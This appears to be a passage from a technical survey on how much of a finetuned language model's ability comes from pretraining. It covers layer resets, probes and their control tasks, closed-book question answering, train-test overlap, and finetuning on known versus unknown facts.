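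Barnett's fictional encyclopedia supports the same conclusion. Pythia already handled English well, but it had more to learn from this dataset during finetuning than from any of the others.

Someone with enough data and computing power can still teach a tamper-resistant model the filtered subject. The model's resistance also doesn't show exactly what it is missing, because filtering out documents on a specialised subject removes both facts and examples of how experts in the field reason. Filters also leave related information behind. If the shop removed every document about coffee, the model would still be trained on documents about spice mills and static electricity, and it could work out part of the missing subject from those.

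### Which tasks need stored content

A task seems to need content from pretraining mostly when the network can't get that content elsewhere. In long summaries and in MTOP, much of the answer is already in the input, and a network pretrained only on random tokens recovers around 80% or more of the gap between random starting weights and ordinary pretraining. These tasks require some pretraining but little knowledge of the subject. Classifying pairs of sentences is partly similar, since comparing words helps even when the network hasn't learned their meanings.

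For other tasks, such as sorting news items by topic and judging product reviews, the inputs of the finetuning set can supply the knowledge needed, at least when they contain tens of megabytes of text. The grinder shop's 1,000 reviews would come to well under one megabyte, so the high shares for self-pretraining may not apply to them.

On SQuAD, pretraining T5 to remove repeats from random tokens closed 57% of the F1 gap between random and normally pretrained starting weights. Pretraining ELECTRA on the SQuAD passages alone (self-pretraining) closed 78%. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, but it suggests that more than half of pretraining's usual advantage requires no knowledge of language. Perhaps another fifth requires knowledge of language that can be learned from the SQuAD passages, and the last fifth requires an outside corpus.

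Pretraining on an outside corpus matters more for very short summaries, choosing plausible continuations and recognising names, particularly in larger networks. It matters most for a specialised subject that neither the input nor a small finetuning set explains. For example, a network can't learn which company makes a particular grinder from pretraining on brackets.

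## Experiments that reset or inspect parts of the network

Changing the pretraining corpus changes every weight in the network, but researchers can also reset only some layers of a pretrained network to random weights before finetuning. If the network then scores lower than it does without the reset, those layers held something that finetuning could not replace. Other researchers inspect the network's internals for a particular ability before and after finetuning.

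### Resetting layers in BERT

Tamkin and colleagues call the first method partial reinitialisation. They kept the first $k$ layers of the 12-layer BERT, gave the layers above them random weights, finetuned the whole network and measured the score. With $k = 12$ this is the ordinary pretrained start, and with $k = 0$ it is nearly a random start, with only the word embeddings still pretrained. A BERT layer adds its result to its input, so the network can learn to bypass a random layer that does harm.

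They used SST-2 (sentiment), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). To separate the effect of the task from that of the amount of data, they finetuned on random samples of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples. CoLA has only 8,500 examples, so it has no result for 50,000.

The value of a pretrained layer depended heavily on the amount of finetuning data. With more examples, the early layers provided more of the improvement, and the middle and later ones mattered less. SST-2 with 500 examples was an exception. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network can learn a substitute for its middle and later layers from a large dataset, but depends on what those layers already do when the dataset is small. More data also made up for missing pretraining in French translation, and in this experiment it seems to make up for the upper layers first.

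The layers where pretrained weights helped most also differed by task. With 5,000 finetuning examples, nearly all the benefit for QNLI came from the first four layers. Performance on SST-2 dropped most when the middle layers had random weights, and the benefit for CoLA was spread more evenly across the layers.

Resetting any single layer had little effect, except for the first layer on CoLA. Neighbouring layers may contain the same information, or the intact layers on either side may make it easy for finetuning to rebuild the reset layer. A layer may therefore have been contributing even if resetting it did little harm.

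Tamkin and colleagues also shuffled BERT's layers before finetuning. The average score fell to only slightly above that of the random start, so pretraining had done more than give each layer good starting values. Weights of the right size recovered part of the gap for T5 but seem to do much less for BERT.

Too little training probably doesn't explain the results either. With 5,000 examples, training for up to ten epochs instead of three made little difference, and a learning rate five times higher for the reset layers didn't help.

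### Early layers in a multilingual network

Resets are more informative when the finetuning data can't replace what they erase. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Performance Gap in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) took XLM-R, a network pretrained on text in many languages, finetuned it only on English examples, and tested it in several languages. The finetuning data contained no Swahili or Urdu, so any knowledge of those languages in the network must come from pretraining.

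Resetting any one of the first ten layers lowered the score, and the first four mattered most. The last two had little influence, and on one task the score rose after a reset. Guo and colleagues think these two layers are specialised for the pretraining task of filling in hidden words, which is of little use after pretraining.

Another experiment reset the first four layers together. Others reset only the attention weights or only the feed-forward weights, which process each position separately.

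| Reset in the first four layers | XNLI: does one sentence imply another? (accuracy) | MLQA: answering questions about a passage (F1) | Finding names in text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.7 | 64.7 | 61.2 |
| Attention weights | 68.1 | 50.1 | 52.5 |
| Feed-forward weights | 67.6 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| All weights | 64.0 | 28.7 | 45.1 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that knowledge shared between languages is stored mainly in the early layers, especially in their feed-forward weights. Freezing those weights during finetuning raised the scores slightly, to 75.2, 66.3 and 61.8, so ordinary finetuning on English seems to damage the weights a little.

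Losing one layer hurt XLM-R more clearly than BERT, perhaps because English examples can restore a network's ability to process English but not Urdu. Some of the damage may not be specific to languages other than English, though. The scores in the table are averages over all the test languages, including English, and losing four layers of general language processing would probably lower the score in every language.

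### Probes and their controls

A reset shows that some weights were useful without showing what they did. To find out what a layer computes, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train on the layer's output while the network stays frozen. Fadlon and Bar's linear classifier was a probe of this kind. The grinder shop could train a probe to predict from the sixth layer of its base model whether a reviewer was disappointed. If the probe were right 90% of the time, that would suggest, but not prove, that the model already had a disappointment feature.

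But the probe is also trained, so it may only have learned which words tend to appear in bad reviews. It could do that with any network whose output still shows which words the review contained.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a pretrained network built from LSTMs, and with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. "Grinder" might be an adverb in every sentence. Pretraining can't have prepared ELMo for this, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. They define

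$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could memorise nearly anything, so its high score on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

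Hewitt and Liang also ran their probes on an untrained network, an LSTM with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word representations. The table shows the results for the simplest probes. The last column is for a different task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on.

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Grammatical links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
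| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer identifies parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy, but a probe on an untrained network scores within 0.3 points of that. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the layer learned parts of speech. Random weights scramble a word's representation but don't erase it, so a probe can still recognise the word, and many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. The probe on ELMo's second layer scores lower on random tags than the one on the untrained network, which shows that words are harder to recognise from that layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe there must rely on something the network learned. For grammatical links, which depend on the rest of the sentence, probes on the trained layers score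 5 to 10 points higher than those on the untrained network.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, found that random networks also do surprisingly well at encoding whole sentences. They passed pretrained word embeddings through networks with random weights and trained only a linear classifier on the output. The best random network for each of ten tasks scored, on average, 1.7 points below InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought. SkipThought had taken about a month to train, although it used older word embeddings. On SST-2, the best random network scored 83.0 and InferSent scored 83.5.

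Training helped more with word order. In detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, SkipThought scored 69.4 and the best random network 62.9, while InferSent scored only 57.3. The word embeddings evidently hold much of the information these sentence tasks need, and the nearly random BERT with $k = 0$ also kept its word embeddings.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's score on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its own probe, which works by giving the model a prompt, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points less than on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results support the paper's doubt about control tasks. The same kind of linear probe scored 75.7% on random tags with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second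 layer, so the control score also depends on how easily a probe can identify the word from the layer's representation.

Researchers still use these controls, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats a probe with low selectivity as inconclusive. The control has to match the shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning lead to success when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes outperformed the control probes by an average of 0.28 in ROC-AUC (on a scale from 0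 to 1) on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

### When a probe finds nothing

Tamkin and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of BERT and compared the results with those from the resets. On all three tasks, the probes performed near chance for the first six layers. Yet keeping the pretrained weights in those layers and resetting the others gave large gains after finetuning. Strong probe performance at a layer was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high finetuned score.

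The early layers probably do preparatory work, such as combining words into phrases, that can't be used to predict sentiment until later layers build on it. Finetuning can train replacements for those later layers if it has enough data. With 500 examples, the probing and reset results agreed more closely. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that finetuning falls somewhere between probing, which leaves the pretrained weights as they are, and training on so much data that it overwrites them.

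A probe that succeeds and passes its controls is good evidence that the information was in the network before finetuning. Failure is much weaker evidence that the information was missing, because the layer may hold it in a form that a simple probe can't read. Hewitt and Liang concluded that this was true of some of ELMo's information about grammatical links, because larger probes predicted those links more accurately even after tuning for selectivity. So if the shop's probe found no trace of "retention" as a word for leftover grounds, the shop still couldn't be sure that finetuning had taught the model that meaning.

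Even when a probe finds information in a network, the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether its behaviour changes.

### What finetuning does to existing abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made such changes in small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from artificial grammars.

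In their main experiment, a network learned during pretraining to count how often a letter appears in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter a and only 0.1% for b. They then finetuned the network for 10,000 steps to count b's, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more b than a. This allows a shortcut. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's in the string $x$, the network can answer with

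$$g(f(x)), \quad \text{where } g(n) = n + 1.$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper, a small change on top of an existing ability. After finetuning, the network gave the right number of b's on strings with the regularity but did badly on strings without it. It also seemed to have forgotten how to count a's. But removing 5 to 15 neurons brought that ability back and made the network worse at its new task. Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the middle of the network.

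Training the network to count a's again confirmed this. It took about 3,000 steps, only modestly fewer than the 4,500 needed by a network pretrained to count b's instead. When pretraining had included plenty of b's, the ability to count a's returned much faster, within 100 to 1,000 steps.

Finetuning sometimes changed the network more deeply. When pretraining included enough b's and some finetuning strings broke the regularity, the network came to count b's properly. It had not been good at this before, and Jain and colleagues say that it learned the ability during finetuning. Finetuning at a tenth of the pretraining learning rate also changed the network more than finetuning at a hundredth.

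They then used something closer to ordinary language, pretraining small models to write children's stories with features such as a plot twist. They finetuned these models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. One of the three methods of finetuning the twists away cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining had the same share, so the comparison between the two is fair.

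| Steps of retraining | Finetuned, two learning rates | Never saw twists in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12%, 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56%, 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69%, 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75%, 81% | 81% |

The finetuned models had kept something that helped them relearn, although the control model caught up by the end. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and differences of 10 points mean little. The loss is better evidence, and in the finetuned models it fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps, to a level the control never reached.

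This is mostly evidence that old abilities survive finetuning, even finetuning meant to suppress them. It is weaker evidence that finetuning adds nothing, since a network can keep all its old abilities and still learn new ones.

### The same circuit before and after

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examines entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what a text says about each thing in it. For example, after reading that the kettle is in box A and the grinder is in box B, a model should be able to say what box B contains. Language models finetuned on mathematics are substantially better at this than the models they came from.

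The researchers searched for the circuit, or subset of the network's components, that carries out the task. The original model and its finetuned versions used mainly the same circuit, which worked in roughly the same way in each, by tracking the position of the right item. The finetuned models improved mostly because they handled this positional information better. The original circuit's components, when run in the finetuned models, did better than the complete original model.

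This is stronger evidence of prior ability than a probe can give, because it identifies the parts of the network that perform the task. It also shows that finetuning improved those parts, so in the terms of the opening section, it refined existing features instead of merely reusing them. Under Li and Liu's definition, that counts as elicitation if the original model could already produce the right answers within a reasonable number of attempts.

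A model that tracks entities badly still has a mechanism that finetuning can improve. The result may not apply to abilities that the original model lacks entirely, or to post-training much more extensive than finetuning on mathematics.

### How much finetuning discards

Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, found much larger changes. They measured a network's knowledge by its interactions, the effects that parts of an input have together but not separately. Let $v$ be the network's confidence in the right label, as log-odds, when it sees only certain words and the rest are hidden. For the words "no" and "retention" in a positive review, the interaction is

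$$I = v(\text{no, retention}) - v(\text{no}) - v(\text{retention}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

As an invented example, if the four values are 1.5, −0.5, −0.2 and 0, the interaction is 2.2. If it was 0.6 before finetuning, Jiang and colleagues would count 0.6 as preserved and 1.6 as new. If an interaction shrinks or changes sign, they count the lost part as discarded.

One study compared pretrained and finetuned versions of four image networks on three datasets, and of BERT and the smaller DistilBERT on SST-2. Finetuning discarded more than twice as much of what the models had learned in pretraining as it preserved, and added a large amount that was new, especially interactions among many parts of the input.

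The two methods measure different things, so this result need not contradict the work on wrappers. Interactions describe only what affects the output. The network that counted a's and added one produced quite different output but still contained the old count. Jiang and colleagues also had to train a linear classifier on the frozen pretrained network to get labels from it, so their "before" measurement misses anything that classifier couldn't extract. Some of the knowledge they count as new may already have been in the earlier layers.

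The same architectures, trained from random weights on the same data, acquired only 13% to 45% of the interactions that finetuning preserved from the pretrained networks. Finetuning kept a fairly small part of what the pretrained networks computed, but the networks that started from random weights didn't learn most of that part from the task data.

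## Tests with facts the finetuning data does not contain

Inferring what a network knows from its interactions or circuits takes some interpretation. Facts are easier to trace. If researchers finetune a model on questions about where some people were born and it then correctly answers the same questions about other people, the answers can't have come from the finetuning data, because one person's birthplace doesn't reveal another's. In most of the earlier comparisons, the finetuning data could have supplied the knowledge, since even a network with random starting weights can learn from reviews how customers complain.

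### Guessing and knowing

Suppose the grinder shop wants a model that can answer questions about where manufacturers have their head offices. It finetunes the pretrained and random copies on questions about 100 firms, such as "Which city is Torvani in?", and tests them on 100 other firms, such as Halvorn. (The names and figures are invented.) Milan is the most common city in both groups, with 30 firms in each. The random copy has not been trained on any text about Halvorn. It can learn that the answer is always a city and that Milan is the most common one, so it does best by always answering "Milan", which gets 30% right. The pretrained copy gets 65% right.

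The pretrained copy can guess too, so not all of its 65% is knowledge. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of $g$, its score is $s = k + (1-k)g$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{s-g}{1-g} = \frac{0.65-0.30}{1-0.30} = 0.5.$$

By this estimate, the pretrained copy already holds half the answers. The estimate is too high if the pretrained copy guesses better than the randomly initialized one, and it may well do so. "Torvani" sounds Italian, and a model trained on many Italian names could pick Milan even if the firm never appeared in its training data. That answer would still draw on knowledge from pretraining, but not on the fact the question is meant to test.

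A stricter test uses only firms whose city never appears as an answer in the finetuning data. On these firms the random copy scores about zero, so nearly all of the pretrained copy's right answers must come from pretraining.

### Closed-book question answering

The best-known test of facts held in a model's weights is closed-book question answering, in which the model answers questions without consulting any documents. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) finetuned T5 models of several sizes on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, whose questions come from web searches, and on TriviaQA, whose questions come from quiz websites. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

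| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra pretraining | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

Roberts and colleagues didn't finetune a model from random weights, but the two models in the last two rows had the same finetuning and differed only in pretraining. One had extra pretraining, in which it filled in names and dates hidden in sentences from Wikipedia. In a similar experiment, hiding random pieces of the same sentences brought no significant improvement, so the gain came from practice on names and dates. That practice probably stored more facts in the weights, though it may also have made the model better at producing a name when a question calls for one.

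Exact matching undercounts the models' correct answers. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that it had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. The others differed from the reference answer only in phrasing, were correct but missing from the references, or responded to questions that nobody could answer without more context.

### Repeated questions and answers

The training and test questions often ask about the same things, which makes these scores weaker evidence of stored facts. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of the three collections by hand. Between 28% and 34% had a paraphrase in the training set, usually differing by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Between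 58% and 72% of all test answers also occurred as answers in training.

They then split the test scores accordingly. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions for the 11-billion-weight T5, which had extra pretraining, and for BART, a weaker pretrained model. The last column is for a program that finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| Test questions | Share of the test set | T5 | BART | Look-up program |
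|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question repeated from training | 32.5% | 77.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Only the answer repeated | 31.1% | 22.2 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Neither repeated | 36.4% | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Repeated questions account for about 25 of T5's 36.6 overall points, based on multiplying their share of the test by T5's score on them. BART scored 26.5 overall and the look-up program scored 26.7, so BART's total is hardly evidence that it had stored any facts.

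T5's 9.4% in the bottom row is much stronger evidence, because neither the questions nor the answers occurred in the training set. T5 scored 22.0% on the corresponding WebQuestions questions. A little overlap may remain, because T5 had also trained on some extra questions that Lewis and colleagues didn't check. These figures probably understate how much T5 knew about the test questions in general, because common answers such as countries tend to appear in both sets, which leaves the obscure ones for the bottom row. Even the best system that could consult Wikipedia fell from 51.4% overall to 34.5% on those questions.

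### How finetuning biases the answers

Testing a model only on answers absent from its finetuning data keeps guessing from raising its score, but it biases the score downward. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) finetuned an 11-billion-weight T5 to complete sentences such as "Marat Makhmutov was born in ___". They built three pairs of training and test sets, each with 30,000 training sentences, that differed in how closely the training answers resembled the test answers. The scores are the percentage of sentences for which the model's first choice was right, averaged over types of fact.

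| Training answers compared with test answers | No examples | A few examples in the prompt | Finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same, similarly common | 35.2 | 47.0 | 51.9 |
| Mostly the same, but all equally common in training | 35.2 | 42.8 | 43.6 |
| No answers in common | 19.5 | 27.0 | 18.0 |

The first two rows use the same test set, but finetuning raised the score by 16.7 points in the first and 8.4 in the second. About half of the larger gain therefore seems to depend on training answers that were as common as those in the test, which means the model had partly learned which answers were likely.

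The rest of the gain came from learning what kind of answer was expected. Before finetuning, T5 sometimes answered a birthplace question with a year, and often with a country instead of a city. On the first dataset, finetuning corrected 115 wrong birthplaces. In 90 of those cases, the model had already named the right country, so it had at least part of the fact and needed to learn how precise to be.

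In the third row, finetuning did more harm than good. Before finetuning, the model got 63 birthplaces right. Afterwards it got only 3 of those right, and for 59 of the other 60 it gave a place that had been an answer in training. Kazemi and colleagues call this range shift. They also describe a related effect, frequency shock, in which a model gives rare answers too often after seeing them unusually often in finetuning. For example, the model correctly gave Moscow as Makhmutov's birthplace before finetuning, but gave Baku after finetuning on equal numbers of people born in the two cities.

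The original answers could still be recovered. When Kazemi and colleagues averaged the finetuned model's scores for each answer with the original model's, the result in the third test was 22.0%, better than either model alone. So neither version of the test measures stored facts exactly. A model with random starting weights may gain from guessing when the training and test answers overlap, and a pretrained model may fail to produce some of the facts it stores when they don't.

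### Facts held and facts applied

A model may also be able to state a fact in response to one kind of prompt but fail to use it in another task. In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) first identified which of 34,000 encyclopedic facts each model could complete correctly. They then used only those facts to build a second task, in which the model had to find the sentence that correctly answered a question (such as where Barack Obama graduated from) among hundreds of wrong or irrelevant ones. They finetuned each model on 60% of the facts it had completed correctly and tested it on the other 40%.

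Every model fell well short of a perfect score, although it had already given each of the answers. Larger models could complete more facts but didn't apply a larger share of them. In OPT, a family of open models, the version with 125 million weights could complete 34% of the facts, but only the version with 13 billion could apply that many. All the models did much worse when tested on types of fact missing from the finetuning data, such as birthplaces after finetuning on universities and employers.

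Some of this gap may come from the first step, which drew out the facts. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained a prompt for each type of fact, and such a prompt can learn which answers are common. If a model answered that someone was born in London only because the prompt favoured London, it would have no fact to apply in the second task. This is unlikely to explain the drop on new types of fact, though, since the facts in both tests came from the same first step.

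*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) describes a similar problem with BART, which struggled both to remember details and to answer questions about those it did remember. A low score in closed-book question answering can therefore mean either that the model lacks the facts or that finetuning hasn't taught it to use them.

### Finetuning on known and unknown facts

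If finetuning mainly brings out stored facts, it shouldn't matter much whether the examples themselves are new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question with ten different prompts and took 17 answers per prompt, one made up of the model's most likely words and 16 sampled with some randomness. They sorted the facts by the results:

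- Highly known: the most likely answer is right with all ten prompts (24% of the facts).
- Maybe known: it is right with some prompts (23%).
- Weakly known: it is never right, but at least one of the random samples is (17%).
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right (36%).

This is a practical version of the accessible support that Li and Liu propose, limited to 170 samples. Taking more samples would presumably move some facts out of the unknown group.

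Gekhman and colleagues finetuned the model on facts from one group at a time and tested it on other facts. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, followed by the accuracy after 50 epochs, when the model had learned all its training examples.

| Finetuned only on | All test facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
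| Highly known facts | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.1 / 58.8 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| Maybe known facts | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 | 69.9 / 68.2 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| Weakly known facts | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 | 59.2 / 55.8 | 0.4 / 2.2 |
| Unknown facts | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 52.9 / 36.6 | 0.6 / 3.2 |

The first figures in the bottom row are good evidence for the third step of the usual inference. The finetuning examples contained no facts the model knew, yet it still gave 95.6% of the highly known ones afterward. In the last column, finetuning on other facts never raised accuracy above 3.2% on questions the model couldn't answer before, and some of those correct answers may be luck. But a model that already answers correctly with every prompt hardly needs finetuning to bring the fact out, so the 95.6% mostly shows that early finetuning did no harm. The maybe known facts are more informative.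 The model's accuracy on them varied by 17 points depending on which facts it was finetuned on, and was highest after finetuning on other maybe known facts.

The second figures show the cost of learning new facts. With a mixture of known and unknown examples, the model learned the known ones much faster. At the best stopping point it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the dataset made almost no difference. With longer training it learned them as well, and its answers to other questions got worse. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the accuracy (in percent) after each epoch:

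$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the examples are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything should score about 36.4%. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on types of fact that weren't in the finetuning data, but the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0.

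Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that finetuning teaches them to use those facts better. But their results also show that finetuning can add facts. The model learned every new fact in its training set, although it learned them slowly and became less accurate on other facts as a result.

### Why little-known facts do harm

Finetuning can also do harm when the facts are little known rather than new. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) found that finetuning on true but little-known facts gave 5 to 10% lower accuracy than finetuning on well-known ones. This held for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on three sets of questions. Training on only the better-known half of the data worked as well as training on all of it, or better.

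Their explanation is that a model can answer a question in two ways. It can use what it has stored about the name in the question, or it can ignore the name and give a likely answer for that kind of question. When the model has stored little about the facts in the finetuning data, the second way reduces the error faster, so training strengthens it. The model then also uses it on questions it could have answered properly.

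A small calculation with the grinder makers shows how this works. The model's attention divides between the name "Halvorn", with share $a$, and the words "which city", with share $1-a$. The name supports the right answer, Graz, with a strength of 6. The other words support Milan with a strength of 2, because Milan is common. (These numbers are invented.) Graz wins if

$$6a > 2(1-a), \quad \text{that is, if } a > 0.25.$$

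With equal attention to both, the model answers "Graz". If finetuning reduces $a$ to 0.2, Graz scores 1.2 and Milan scores 1.6, so the model answers "Milan", even though the link between Halvorn and Graz is as strong as before. For a better-known firm with a link of strength 10, the right answer still scores higher, at 2.0 to 1.6.

Ghosal and colleagues proved that finetuning can shift attention in this way in a transformer with one layer. Let $\phi(s)$ be the embedding of the name and $\phi(p)$ the embedding of the question words, which they treat as a single token. Each training step changes the attention weights in proportion to

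$$(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\left(\phi(s)\phi(p)^{\top} - \phi(p)\phi(p)^{\top}\right).$$

Here $s_{\text{rel}}$ measures how much the information stored with the name would help correct the model's current answer, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measures the same for the question words. In the second bracket, the first product raises attention to the name, and the second raises attention to the question words. If $s_{\text{rel}}$ is smaller than $p_{\text{rel}}$, as it may be for a little-known fact, the training step moves attention away from the name. Every question of the same type contains the same $\phi(p)$, so such a step on one obscure firm lowers attention to the name for all firms.

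To test this in Llama, they finetuned two copies on questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were always "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One copy was trained on well-known subjects and the other on obscure ones, and both were tested only on questions with other answers. Without finetuning or examples, the model scored 20.1%. It scored 44.5% after training on well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The copy trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the names, as the theory predicts, but this doesn't prove that the lower attention caused the errors. They suggest a more direct test for future work, which is to correct the attention during finetuning.

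Both finetuned copies improved a lot here, although no test answer had occurred in training. This seems to conflict with the third row of Kazemi and colleagues' results, where finetuning lowered the score. The models' starting points may explain the difference. T5 was pretrained to fill in blanks, so it could already do the task fairly well and had little to learn from finetuning apart from the bias. Llama had to learn to give short answers to questions, and that improvement may have outweighed the bias towards "actor".

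### Facts that finetuning cannot extract

In all these studies, the researchers had to estimate what the model had learned in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, controlled it by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained small GPT-2 models on all the biographies, finetuned them on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses this design, points out that no fact can be derived from the others.

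When pretraining included one biography per person, the models memorised the texts but could not answer questions about people outside the finetuning data. A sequel with the same title, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives the average accuracy as 9.7%. Some of that must be guesswork, since many of the employers have their headquarters in New York. Allen-Zhu and Li tried larger models, longer pretraining and different finetuning settings, but none helped. When pretraining instead included five biographies of each person, which gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

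Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where in the text the model had encoded each fact. When the model had trained on varied biographies of each person, a probe could read the person's employer or birth city from the model's representation of the name alone. When it had trained on only one biography per person, the information was spread over the other words in the text. The training task may explain this difference. If Forger's biography always has the same wording, the model can learn to predict "Princeton" from the whole passage before it, including her date of birth, without connecting Princeton with her name. A question gives only the name, so the words that would have triggered the answer are missing. When the sentences change order and wording, the name is the only clue that is always there.

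The main complication for any test with unseen facts is that a model can store a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. A model that had memorised 100,000 biographies but could not answer questions about them would presumably score about as well as a randomly initialised model that guessed. Comparing their scores would wrongly suggest that pretraining had taught the first model nothing about these people. A wrong answer to a held-out question is therefore only weak evidence that the fact is missing, although a right answer is strong evidence that it is stored. On this test alone, a model trained on each fact once would look much like one trained on a corpus with the subject removed.

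This result also complicates the idea that finetuning is for teaching a model to use what it knows, because here the facts were in the weights and finetuning couldn't make them usable. Mixing the questions about half the people into pretraining did work. With one biography per person, the model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. The order of training mattered, as it did for the practice with stacks.

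It is unclear how often this happens in real models. Most well-known facts should be extractable, because many people have written about any famous person in different ways, but rare facts may appear only once or twice in a corpus. When only some people, the "celebrities", had several biographies, accuracy also rose significantly for people with just one, perhaps because the model had learned to attach facts to names in general. A real corpus covers many celebrities, so the problem is probably less severe in real models than in the experiment with single biographies.

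### Putting new facts into a trained model

PaLM 2-S learned new facts when it saw the same questions and answers up to 50 times. But a model can learn to repeat an answer without being able to use the fact, and the biographies suggest that seeing a fact in varied forms matters for using it. Researchers who want to add knowledge to a trained model therefore often have another model rewrite the source documents in different forms, then train on both the originals and the rewrites.

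Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested this on OLMo-2, an open family of models, using 36 documents published after its training data was collected. The documents were twelve computer science papers, twelve legal opinions and twelve medical case reports. A language model rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. The researchers then trained OLMo-2 for another 100 steps, mixing this material with general text in every batch. They call this continued pretraining, but like finetuning, it trains an existing model on a small amount of new material.

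The comparison kept the number of tokens about the documents the same by showing the originals more often to a model trained on them alone. These results are for the 7-billion-weight model in a version of the experiment that stayed close to the original pretraining conditions.

| Text about the documents | Multiple-choice questions on stated facts | Multiple-choice questions that need inference | Log-probability of the right words |
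|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
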